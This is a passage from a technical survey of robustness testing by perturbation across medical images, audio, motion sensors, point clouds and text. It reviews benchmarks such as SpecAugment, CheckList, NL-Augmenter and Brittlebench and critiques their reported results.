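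The researchers also trained on the medical corruptions and compared the results with RandAugment, limited to one operation per image. A small network trained with neither scored 84.1 on the corrupted test images, using the same kind of measure as the chest X-ray study but multiplied by 100. RandAugment added 3.9 points and the medical corruptions added 9.2, but the test used those same medical corruptions. When the researchers left the group being tested, such as noise or blur, out of training, the gain from the medical corruptions fell to 4.0 points. The medical corruptions then did better than RandAugment on five datasets, worse on six and the same on one. Most of their apparent advantage came from training on the test corruptions, and medical knowledge added little in this experiment.

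In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) built MediMeta-C by applying the same general corruptions, at five severities, to images of blood cells, mammograms, chest X-rays and two kinds of retinal image. They count seven corruptions but name eight: Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. They criticize MedMNIST-C for using low-resolution images and corruptions specific to each kind of imaging, and for ignoring that medical images contain less fine detail than photographs.

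The objection about resolution is only partly fair, since MedMNIST-C's images are 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers. Imam and colleagues show that their corruptions change a network's representations and treat this as evidence of realism, but unrealistic corruptions would also change them.

All eight general corruptions also appear in MedMNIST-C's list for skin images, so the dispute is mostly about which corruptions to apply to which images. For example, MediMeta-C applies zoom blur to chest X-rays, and MedMNIST-C does not. Using one list for all kinds of imaging makes them easier to compare, but some tests may then represent faults that the equipment rarely produces.

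Imam and colleagues used both benchmarks to test five models that take medical images with text, and report severe performance losses under corruption. Training one of the models further on up to 10% of the clean training images made it more robust.

Each benchmark applies its own corruptions to its own images, so these tests don't directly compare the two approaches. Both include breast images, but MediMeta-C uses mammograms and MedMNIST-C uses ultrasound. A direct comparison would apply both families of corruptions to the same images, then check which one better predicts a model's errors on scans with real faults.

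## Audio, motion sensors and point clouds

Many sound classifiers are image networks that take spectrograms as input. A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical. The simplest way to perturb a sound for such a network is to alter its spectrogram as if it were a photograph. Nanni, Maguolo and Paci (2019) tried this in *Data augmentation approaches for improving animal audio classification* when training networks to recognise animal sounds, and it lowered accuracy every time.

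### Photograph operations on spectrograms

The experiments used 2,762 bird sounds, mostly from 11 North American species, and about 3,000 cat sounds in ten classes such as "angry" and "mother call". Five networks already trained on photographs were trained further on spectrograms: VGG16, VGG19, two versions of GoogLeNet, and a second VGG16 with a batch size of 30 throughout. For each collection, accuracy was averaged over ten runs, each testing on a different tenth of the sounds after training on the rest.

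They compared no augmentation with four sets of operations:

- Image operations: mirroring from left to right and from top to bottom (each with 50% probability), enlarging up to two times along each axis, rotating by up to 10 degrees, and shifting by up to 5 pixels.
- Basic audio operations: small changes of speed, pitch, volume and starting time, and added noise.
- Wider audio operations: 11 altered copies of each recording, made by noise, distortion, changes of pitch and similar effects.
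- Spectrogram operations designed for sound: six altered copies of each spectrogram, made by shifting pitch and time, stretching time, masking, and mixing sounds from the same class.

| Sounds | Network | None | Image | Basic audio | Wider audio | Spectrogram, for sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | GoogLeNet | 82.98% | 76.44% | 85.12% | 85.25% | 88.68% |
| Cats | GoogLeNet (places) | 85.15% | 72.20% | 86.34% | 88.27% | 89.19% |
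| Cats | VGG16 | 84.07% | 77.02% | 86.64% | 88.20% | 90.71% |
| Cats | VGG19 | 83.05% | 78.47% | 85.59% | 86.71% | 90.68% |
| Cats | VGG16, batches of 30 | – | 78.15% | 84.71% | 88.47% | 91.22% |
| Birds | GoogLeNet | 92.41% | 83.76% | 94.66% | 95.32% | 90.51% |
| Birds | GoogLeNet (places) | 92.94% | 85.85% | 94.81% | 95.51% | 92.41% |
| Birds | VGG16 | 95.30% | 91.45% | 95.59% | 95.88% | 90.83% |
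| Birds | VGG19 | 95.19% | 91.27% | 95.77% | 96.06% | 92.26% |
| Birds | VGG16, batches of 30 | – | 90.85% | 95.84% | 26.98% | 91.24% |

Image operations cost between 4 and 13 points, while both sets of audio operations raised accuracy for every network that had a baseline. (The 26.98% comes from a network that failed to learn at all.)

Nanni and colleagues point to reflection as an operation that makes little sense here. Let p(t) be the pitch of a call at time t, T its length and F the highest frequency in the picture. Then

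mirrored left to right: p(T − t)

mirrored top to bottom: F − p(t)

If a call rises from 2 to 4 kHz in a spectrogram that reaches 8 kHz, a left-right reflection makes it fall from 4 to 2 kHz, and a top-bottom reflection makes it fall from 6 to 4 kHz. Both together make it rise from 4 to 6 kHz. Since each reflection is applied half the time, half of the altered copies of a rising call are falling calls, still labelled with the original species. Rotation causes a similar problem by turning a steady note into a glide. A small sideways shift is harmless because it only changes when the call starts.

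The experiment can't show which operation caused the poor results, because the networks received all the image operations as one set. Networks with image operations also trained for 60 passes through the data instead of 30, and the two GoogLeNets had ten times the usual learning rate because they learned poorly without it. These changes were meant to help the image operations, so they probably don't explain the poor results.

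Operations designed for sound didn't always help either. The last set raised accuracy on cats by 4 to 8 points but lowered it on birds by 0.5 to 4.5. The drop doesn't seem to come from changing the exact pitch and timing that might identify a bird's species, because the wider audio operations also changed both and they helped.

### Masking bands of time and frequency

*SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019) applies to speech Cutout's idea that a model should cope when part of its input is missing, but replaces Cutout's blank square with bands. It blanks out a horizontal band of the spectrogram, which removes some frequencies for the whole recording, or a vertical band, which removes all sound for a moment. A poor microphone can lose a range of frequencies and a bad connection can drop a moment of sound, but a small blank square in a spectrogram has no such obvious cause.

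*SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets* (2019) describes three operations. Frequency masking draws a random width f between 0 and a maximum F, then a random starting frequency, and blanks out the f neighbouring frequency channels from there. Time masking works the same way along the time axis. Time warping shifts part of the recording slightly earlier or later and stretches the rest to fit. This later paper also adapts the time masks to the length of the recording, with at most 20 masks, because a fixed amount of masking could remove much of a short recording and hardly affect a long one.

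The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / (words in the correct transcript)

On the harder of two test sets of audiobook recordings, Park and colleagues reached a word error rate of 6.8%, compared with 7.5% for the best earlier system. Adding a separate language model lowered the rate to 5.8%. On telephone conversations from the Switchboard collection, they reached 7.2%, compared with the previous best of 8.3%. These figures compare whole systems, which differ in more than their augmentation. The models were also trained with masks but tested on ordinary recordings, so the figures don't measure how well they handle missing sound.

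Masking has stayed in use longer than time warping. *MultiMed-ST* (2025), a paper on medical speech translation, still uses both kinds of mask but omits time warping, citing Park and colleagues' finding that it required the most computation and had the least influence.

Time masks need more care in robustness testing than in training. If a mask silences the word "not", the original transcript no longer matches what can be heard. Testers should either keep masks shorter than a word or remove the silenced words from the reference transcript.

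### Random selection from a list of audio operations

Kumar, Turab and colleagues (2023), in *AudRandAug*, kept RandAugment's random choice of operations but replaced its list. The new one contains changes to the recording itself, such as noise, pitch shifts, time stretching, filtering and changes of volume. Each operation has its own strength, where RandAugment uses one strength for all. They trained classifiers on spoken digits and on city sounds:

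| Network and data | No augmentation | Volume change alone | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | 92.00% | 96.50% | 97.16% |
| Small network, city sounds | 95.00% | 97.32% | 96.37% |
| VGG, digits | 95.95% | 98.66% | 98.92% |
| VGG, city sounds | 96.37% | 97.09% | 98.63% |

This is weak evidence for random selection, because changing only the volume did almost as well on digits and did better with the small network on city sounds. Kumar and colleagues write that their table includes only operations that improved accuracy, but several lowered it. Time stretching, for example, took VGG from 96.37% to 91.17% on city sounds. In describing "reverse", they also confuse playing a sound backwards with inverting its waveform, which people can hardly hear. The experiment does show that the search method is easy to carry over to audio once somebody has written a suitable list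 of operations.

### Testing speech recognisers

The speech benchmark by Shah and colleagues tests finished models. Its 114 perturbations include noise, echo, changes of pitch and tempo, filters, and musical effects such as tremolo. The benchmark also includes computer-generated speech and real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties, which are hard to simulate.

Most of the artificial perturbations have four severities. Speech plays 1.25 to 2 times as fast, its pitch shifts by a quarter of an octave to a full octave, and echoes arrive after 125 to 1,000 milliseconds. The noise levels are less certain, because the paper's text gives signal-to-noise ratios from 40 down to 10 decibels, but its table of settings gives 30 down to 0, where the noise is as strong as the speech.

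Shah and colleagues subtract each model's word error rate on clean speech and then divide by an estimate of difficulty:

normalised loss = (word error rate when perturbed − word error rate when clean) / (estimated loss of speech quality)

The estimate of difficulty comes from two programs that predict how people would rate the sound, whereas ImageNet-C uses an older model's errors. This avoids depending on one old speech recogniser, but a recording can sound unpleasant and still be easy to understand. The estimates also don't always rise with severity. The echo with the longest delay counts as slightly easier (50.6) than the one with the shortest (54.1).

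These are some of the results for English. The columns between the first and last show the normalised loss, where lower is better. The last column shows the plain increase in word error rate under attacks computed separately for each recording.

| Model | Clean word error rate | Background noise | Special effects | Echo and room acoustics | Accents | Average | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
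| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 15.0 | 69.1 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0 | 4.4 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 17.5 | 61.7 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 53.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 19.0 | 24.1 | 37.3 | 60.6 | 42.4 | 31.1 |

Whisper large-v2 was the most robust model on average, although Canary then topped a public leaderboard based on ordinary recordings. Whisper's lead over Parakeet is less clear, because it lost 2 points less under perturbation but started about 2 points worse on clean speech. (These differences are in different units because of the normalisation.) For special effects and room acoustics, Whisper's advantage is too large to be explained by its worse score on clean speech.

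Whisper was trained with SpecAugment as its only augmentation, so SpecAugment's masks may have contributed to its robustness. Shah and colleagues instead credit varied training data, which may have included music, film soundtracks and speech recorded in many kinds of room. Across the models they tested, robustness was more closely related to model size than to hours of training speech.

Robustness to ordinary perturbations did not transfer to attacks. The wav2vec model was the worst of these four on every ordinary category but the best under attacks on individual recordings. Results also differed between languages. Canary's word error rate rose by 205 points on accented Spanish, which is possible because a model can add more words than the correct transcript contains.

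### Familiar recordings under new noise

Adding noise to a public test set doesn't make its recordings unfamiliar to a model. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, tested 11 open speech recognisers on VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches whose official transcripts contain many errors. They used a panel of four models to find 1,113 places where the transcript contradicts the audio. Human annotations, available for part of the collection, confirmed 93% of them.

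The six models with the lowest word error rates on this benchmark (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced 18% to 30% of the transcript errors. Every model with an error rate of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. For example, the official transcripts leave out "thank you" before "Mr President", and several of the best-scoring models leave it out too, although they can transcribe it when given only that part of the recording.

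The researchers then added noise or the echo of a real room to the recordings:

| Model | Transcript errors reproduced, original sound | With noise at 10 decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 29% | 29% |
| Canary-Qwen | 22% | 3% |
| Higgs Audio | 20% | 7% |
| Parakeet-TDT | 17% | 4% |

For Cohere's model, the figure under echo was still 26%. A low error rate on a perturbed public benchmark may therefore partly reflect the model's familiarity with the original. This concern applies to the benchmark by Shah and colleagues and to newer ones built the same way, such as Whisper-RIR-Mega (2026), which pairs clean recordings with versions that have echo.

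Lebryk and colleagues also used a perturbation that changes the correct answer. They silenced the numbers in recordings, so a faithful transcript would leave them out. On LibriSpeech audiobooks, which Shah and colleagues also use, the models with the highest rates wrote the exact missing number about 40% of the time. Guessing from the rest of the sentence explains only part of this. For parliamentary speech, the sound around the gap gave several models much less help in recovering the number when a computer-generated voice unrelated to the benchmark read the same sentences.

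Using new recordings addresses this problem better than adding new noise. On parliamentary speeches from June 2026, after the models' training had ended, Cohere's model reproduced 12% of the transcript errors, compared with 30% on the benchmark. Perturbing fresh or private recordings would test robustness without this advantage.

### Motion sensors

A motion sensor on the wrist records acceleration along three axes. Few people can tell from a plot of these readings whether a change has turned walking into climbing stairs, whereas they can see that a rotated photograph still shows a dog. *Data Augmentation of Wearable Sensor Data for Parkinson's Disease Monitoring* (2017) notes this difficulty and justifies each change it makes to the data by something that happens to real sensors, rather than by eye.

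Rotation imitates a sensor that sits differently on the body. If a(t) is the list of three readings at time t, the rotated recording is

a′(t) = R × a(t)

where R is the same rotation throughout. This changes the direction of every reading but not its strength or timing, so a watch worn on the inside of the wrist still records the same steps. It would be unfair if the task were to tell standing from lying with a sensor fixed to the chest, because the direction of gravity is then the main clue.

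The name "rotation" can be misleading, because for a single-channel signal it usually means reversing the sign, which turns peaks into troughs. In *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Time Series Classification* (2020), this operation lowered the overall accuracy of every type of network trained on a large archive of general time series. Many of the datasets depend on the shape of the curve, and changing a sensor's placement would not turn an ordinary curve upside down.

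A related operation reorders the x, y and z axes. *Detecting Informative Channels* (2025) describes all six possible orders as rotations, but only three are. The other three exchange two axes, which produces a mirror image. Repositioning the watch cannot cause this, though making the mirrored movement with the other arm might.

Time warping smoothly speeds up some parts of a recording and slows down others:

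a′(t) = a(w(t))

where w always increases, so events stay in order. This imitates people who perform the same movement at different speeds. But if the speed is part of the answer, it can do harm. Speeding up a tremor of five beats a second by 20% gives one of six.

Reordering, often called permutation, cuts the recording into pieces and shuffles them. A few seconds of steady walking look much like the next few, so shuffling them may do little damage. Sitting down and standing up contain similar movements in a different order, so shuffling can remove the information that distinguishes them. In the 2020 survey's rankings by type of data and network, permutation did worst and sign reversal second worst.

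*Chronic-Pain Protective Behavior Detection with Deep Learning* (2019) provides a clearer test of timing. The task was to recognise the guarded way people with chronic pain move. The researchers trained on all participants but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each participant. Playing the recordings backwards was the only augmentation that did worse than no augmentation. Reversal turns sitting down into something like standing up, but it also moves the hesitation before a movement to after it. Adding small random errors and deleting some readings worked better. Both keep the readings in order and resemble faults of real sensors.

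Heart traces tolerate even less distortion. *Empirical Study of Mix-based Data Augmentation Methods in Physiological Time Series Data* (2023) cites earlier work in which rotation, permutation and warping could harm the classification of these traces. Doctors read both the shape of each beat and the time between beats, so all three operations can alter the diagnosis.

All these results come from training, not from robustness tests. *Sensor Data Augmentation by Resampling for Contrastive Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (2021) criticizes researchers for taking most of the common operations from general time series without considering how sensors behave. One alternative is to learn the perturbations, as viewmaker networks do for speech and wearable-sensor data.

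### Point clouds

A point cloud describes an object as a set of points, each with three coordinates. Point clouds can come from laser scanners or from computer models of objects. A tester can perturb one only by moving, adding or removing points, because it has no pixels to blur or recolour.

Two benchmarks copy the layout and training rule of ImageNet-C but replace all of its operations. Both start from ModelNet40, a collection of about 12,300 computer models in 40 classes such as aeroplanes and chairs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions*, wrote 15 corruptions in three groups:

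- Density: hiding the parts that a viewer or laser scanner could not see, removing clusters of points, and making some regions denser or sparser.
- Noise: moving points slightly, moving a few points a long way, and adding stray points near the object or around it.
- Transformation: rotating by up to 15 degrees, slanting the object, and bending it in three ways.

*Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (Ren, Pan and Liu, 2022) instead reduces real faults to seven basic operations: stretching, rotating, moving points slightly, and adding or removing points either locally or everywhere. For example, a scan that includes some background becomes a combination of local and global additions. This makes the cause of a failure easier to identify, but Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the basic operations don't fully reproduce real faults.

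Sun and colleagues leave out changes of size because most systems first rescale every object to a standard size, which undoes the change. Ren and colleagues include them, but stretch each axis by a different amount, which rescaling can't undo.

For corruptions that hide parts of an object, Sun and colleagues used five viewing angles instead of five severities because they couldn't rank these corruptions by strength. An average over the five "levels" is therefore an average over viewing angles.

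Across six ordinary networks, errors rose from about 7% on clean objects to 26.1% on corrupted ones. The simulated laser scanner caused the most errors (71.6%), followed by hidden parts (55.0%) and stray background points (48.0%). PointNet misclassified 93.6% of objects with stray background points, while RSCNN, which ignores points beyond a fixed distance when it looks for neighbours, misclassified only 18.3%. PointNet did better than the others when point density changed, because it doesn't rely on small neighbourhoods of points.

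Sun and colleagues then trained the networks with augmentations that mix two objects, and tested them on the corruptions. Average error rates were:

| Training | Density | Noise | Transformation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.7% | 26.2% | 18.4% | 26.1% |
| PointCutMix-R (merges random points from two objects) | 28.5% | 12.7% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| PointMixup (creates a shape between two objects) | 30.6% | 18.2% | 14.1% | 21.0% |
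| RSMix (joins an intact part of one object to another) | 26.8% | 17.3% | 17.4% | 20.5% |

Each of the three methods helped more than the other two against the corruptions it resembles. In PointCutMix-R, the points of one object act as noise for the other. PointMixup's in-between shapes look smoothly bent, and RSMix produces objects with whole regions missing. The methods hardly changed accuracy on clean objects, so a developer who measured only clean accuracy would have seen little reason to use them.

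Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern with one network, DGCNN. Corruption errors are relative to the same network with ordinary training, so 100% means no change:

| Corruption | Bending (PointWOLF) | Mixing (RSMix) | Both (WOLFMix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching | 93% | 132% | 99% |
| Rotation | 48% | 87% | 45% |
| Points moved slightly | 86% | 87% | 72% |
| Points removed everywhere | 99% | 65% | 70% |
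| Clusters removed | 87% | 59% | 58% |
| Points added everywhere | 81% | 28% | 29% |
| Points added locally | 76% | 63% | 42% |
| Average | 81% | 75% | 59% |

Bending helped most with rotation, and mixing helped most with added points but increased error under stretching. Using both kept most of the gains and removed that added error. For PointNet, however, the combination raised error under stretching from 127% to 212% of the reference and reduced accuracy on clean objects from 90.7% to 88.4%, even though it lowered average error on corrupted objects.

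Neither benchmark shows that its scores predict performance on real scans. This is hard to test because, as Ren and colleagues point out, a scanned chair may also differ in style from the chairs in ModelNet40. Scanning physical copies of the same computer models would separate scanner faults from differences between the objects.

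## Text, and models that take images with text

Text has no equivalent of slightly blurring an image, because even a small edit can change what a sentence means. In "The museum is open on Mondays", replacing "open" with "closed" reverses the meaning. Adding an extra space keeps the meaning the same, though it may change a language model's tokens. People who build perturbation families for text therefore mostly organise them by the kind of edit.

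### Hand-built collections

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for planning tests of language models. The tester draws a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names or typos, and fills it with three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses short, simple examples with known answers. For example, "The food is not poor" should count as positive or neutral.
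- An invariance test applies a label-preserving perturbation and checks that the answer stays the same. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change the predicted sentiment.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to such a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

Like flip rates, invariance and directional tests need no correct labels. These are some of the failure rates for three commercial sentiment classifiers and RoBERTa, a research model:

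| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring characters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| New sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 7.2% |

The commercial models did far worse on the new sentences than under any of these perturbations. Perturbing existing tweets would probably have missed this weakness, since few tweets have that structure. People can write such sentences in bulk with templates like "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and CheckList uses a language model to suggest words for the gaps. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

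An edit that tests invariance in one task can change the correct answer in another. Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* that inserting random words usually leaves a text's topic unchanged but makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. They also use edits meant to change the correct label, such as turning "I love pizza" into "I hate pizza". When they tested classifiers trained only on unmodified text, label-changing edits caused the most errors on five of six datasets.

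Some of those errors are hard to interpret. The researchers borrowed an idea from image training: they joined two documents and expected the classifier to split its prediction between the two topics in proportion to the documents' lengths. A classifier trained on one topic per document has never had to do this, so failing at it is weak evidence of a fault that would matter in use.

Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021), in *NL-Augmenter*, built a much larger collection by inviting other researchers to submit code in return for co-authorship. It began with 117 perturbations. To test robustness, they perturbed a fifth of the validation data for four classifiers, all small by current standards. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in points:

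| What the edit changes | Perturbations tested | Sentiment, short sentences | Duplicate questions | Whether one sentence follows from another | Sentiment, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1–2 | 16.5 | 12.5 | 31.0 | 26.0 |
| Word forms | 2 | 25.5 | 21.5 | 28.5 | 4.5 |
| Choice of words | 25–30 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Word order | 1–2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Dhole and colleagues conclude that changes to characters and word forms do much more damage than changes of vocabulary. The evidence is thin, because the 31-point loss for character changes comes from a single perturbation and the figures for word forms come from two. Part of the gap also arises because many edits left the input unchanged. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, vocabulary edits altered only 64% of the inputs, while the character edit altered 95%. Dividing by those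 shares gives a loss among changed inputs of about 7 points for vocabulary edits and 33 for the character edit, so most of the gap remains.

The contributors also labelled each perturbation by purpose. Those meant for robustness testing lowered the four classifiers' scores by 8 to 14 points on average, and those meant for training lowered them by 4 to 13. On short sentences, the training perturbations caused the larger drop (13.3 points compared with 9.4), so a perturbation's intended purpose doesn't reliably predict how well it will expose errors.

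The collection also includes operations that swap in antonyms or remove negations, so a tester can't assume that every perturbation preserves the label. But changes of meaning don't seem to explain the losses, because the 22 perturbations that contributors marked as highly meaning-preserving caused larger losses on average than the 20 they marked as possibly changing the meaning.

### Brittlebench

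Recent language models are still sensitive to small edits. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, perturbed six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested eight models, including two commercial ones from 2025. They used four groups of perturbations: word-level changes (typos, dropped minor words, split or merged words, extra spaces), padding (five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt), added context (such as a persona or an emotional appeal), and paraphrases written by the language model GPT-4o. The table gives the loss from the most damaging perturbation in each group, in points, averaged over the benchmarks:

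| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

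Claude Opus 4.5 lost more points from random runs of spaces (6.5) than from typos (4.3), although a reader would find the typos much more distracting. The default setting gives each word a 50% chance of being selected for a typo. Few people type that badly, so these figures probably overstate the losses in ordinary use.

Quotation marks around the prompt caused the largest loss in the table, cutting Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the quotation marks reduced accuracy to 10.7%, well below what guessing among four or five options would give. The model had to put its answer letter inside a special tag for a program to read. A score that low suggests that the model often failed to follow this format, which is a different fault from misunderstanding the question.

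Paraphrases did little harm to most models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may cope well with rewording, or that GPT-4o's paraphrases may be easier because they use more standard language.

To separate hard questions from unstable answers, the researchers divide up the variance in a model's results. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly. Each answer counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so

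total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

The first term is large if the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second is large if its success on a question depends on the wording. The brittleness score is

brittleness = average of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) / total variance

Suppose a model gets half the questions right in every version and the other half wrong in every version. It has 50% accuracy and 0% brittleness. A model that gets each question right in only half the versions also has 50% accuracy, but its brittleness is 100%.

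Wording accounted for about half the variance for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial models. These figures include any random variation in the answers, because the researchers ran each version only once.

The brittleness score is easy to misread because it is a share of the variance, not an amount. Suppose a model gets 97 of 100 questions right in every version and the other three right in half the versions. Its accuracy is 98.5% and its brittleness is 51%. A second model always gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and gets the other 30 right in half the versions. Ten times as many of its answers depend on the wording, but its brittleness is 33%. I would therefore read the score alongside the loss of accuracy.

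The same calculation works for a benchmark if the variance is added up over all models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, wording accounted for more than half the variance. Romanou and colleagues think that many models have reached a similar level on these two benchmarks, which leaves wording as the main difference between them. Guessing may be another reason, at least on GPQA, because a model that doesn't know an answer may guess differently when the wording changes.

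Perturbations also changed which model looked best. A single perturbation altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though this includes cases where two closely matched models traded places. The rank correlations are more informative because they measure how much the order changed, with 1 meaning an identical order. Swapping two neighbours among six models gives a correlation of 0.94. Spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, only slightly more change than one such swap, while line breaks at each end of the prompt gave 0.63.

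Asking a model to reason before answering improved accuracy more than stability. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.8 points under three word-level perturbations when it answered directly and 2.4 points when it reasoned first. Combining perturbations usually increased the loss. On MMLU, some pairs lowered Qwen 3 8B's score by up to about 45%, and the size of the drop depended on which perturbation was applied first.

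The programming results show the largest effects but are the least convincing. Word-level changes cut Qwen 3 32B's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied split words from the prompt into their programs, which then failed to run. But a HumanEval prompt includes the opening lines of the program, where a space inside a name is an error rather than a harmless typo. The researchers checked the meaning of perturbed questions only for the multiple-choice benchmarks, not for HumanEval.

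### Checking that the meaning survives

*AEON* (2022) notes that automatically edited text can produce false alarms and unnatural sentences. Romanou and colleagues checked for false alarms by asking whether the original answer was still correct and the question still contained everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest perturbations and rejected only five. In those five, the edit had changed a critical word, for example by splitting "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time.

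This is probably too favourable, because the experts and the model saw the original question beside the altered one, which made it easy to tell what a garbled word was meant to be. A stricter check would have people answer the altered questions without seeing the originals, as in the video test by Yang and colleagues.

Tran measured how often each of the 11 families in IBM's catalogue of 68 perturbations preserves meaning. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether the meaning was the same in 313 pairs of original and altered texts, three times each. It found the same meaning in every pair altered by formatting, padding or normalisation (such as writing "for example" for "e.g."), a rate of 1.00. The rate was 0.74 for word-level changes and 0.15 for edits that do change the content, which Tran included as a control.

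The judge made errors in both directions. It often marked a text as changed when the edit only added an emotional opening or a persona, although "I'm really eager to know the capital of France" has the same answer as the plain question. Tran considers these verdicts reasonable because the message is different. For a robustness test, however, the judge should be asked whether the correct answer changed, which is what Romanou and colleagues asked.

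In the other direction, the judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". Tran quotes only the start of the rewrite, but it is hard to think of an ending that would give it the same meaning as the original question.

All 313 pairs come from six source texts, so the rates mainly show that the method works. In another benchmark, the share of word-level edits that spoil the questions could differ from the quarter suggested by the rate of 0.74.

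Even edits that pass such a check can change a model's answers. On 1,172 science questions, swapping easily confused words changed about fifty answers from each of Tran's models and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.85 points, or about ten questions. If all fifty answers changed between right and wrong, about 30 became wrong and 20 became right. One model correctly chose wind for the original version of a question, but chose snow when it was altered to "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the changed answers, because the models ranked fixed answer choices by probability and did not generate text.

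### Averaging over altered text

When edits change many answers in both directions, averaging over several altered copies might cancel some of the errors. Lu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation*, tried this with a classifier that labels online comments as toxic or not. They did not retrain it. Its accuracy was 92.3%, and they averaged its prediction for the original comment with its predictions for altered copies:

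| Altered copies | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| One copy with one word changed | No significant gain |
| Four copies, each with a different kind of word change | No significant gain |
| Four copies with the same kind of word change | +0.6 to +0.9 |
| Sixteen copies, four from each of four kinds | +0.8 to +1.0 |

Inserting, deleting and substituting words each lowered accuracy when the classifier saw only the altered comment. Averaging helped because the copies' predictions overlapped more often when it corrected an error (about 51% of the time) than when it introduced one (23%).

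This explanation doesn't account for the second row, where four copies with different kinds of change gave no significant gain, even though they should benefit from agreement too. The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence, because they used ten heavily overlapping samples, each containing 80% of the same test set. The gains may well be real, but results from one classifier on one dataset aren't enough to recommend a general recipe.

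Altering characters never helped averaging. Lu and colleagues suggest that a changed letter can turn a word into fragments with an unrelated meaning. Yet Harel-Canada and colleagues found that inserting random characters was among the most useful single operations in training, raising accuracy by an average of 3.55% when classifiers had only ten examples per class. The experiments used different tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the pattern seen with images, where a perturbation can help training without helping averaging.

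### People and language models writing tests together

A fixed list of edits can only find the failures that someone planned for. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, describe AdaTest, in which a language model suggests tests and a person decides which are valid:

1. The user chooses a topic, such as negated praise, and starts with a few tests.
2. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, sees about seven of them and typically writes 25 to 150 more.
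3. The tool runs these on the target model and puts the worst failures first.
4. The user looks at the top few, keeps the valid ones, and repeats the process with those as examples.

This lets the user work towards a failure gradually. One user began with "This is not good", which a sentiment classifier correctly labeled negative. A few rounds later, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier labeled positive with 94% confidence.

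Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with two ways of writing tests by hand. Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Twenty-four people without technical training found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with an interface that only showed the model's predictions as they typed. The second comparison is biased toward AdaTest because everyone used the plain interface first and could learn from it. The researchers estimate that learning accounts for at most a factor of 2.5, which would still leave AdaTest about four times as fast.

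These rates measure how quickly people find failures, not how often a model fails in use, because the process deliberately targets weak points. Most of the tests are also new sentences rather than perturbed versions of existing ones, although AdaTest can include invariance tests.

A person is involved because GPT-3's suggestions were often invalid, though fully automatic generation would remove the slowest step. For example, one suggestion was that "I'm tired of being silenced" should not count as negative. Ribeiro and Lundberg don't report what share of suggestions were invalid, but they removed invalid tests before counting failures, so the speed figures already account for them.

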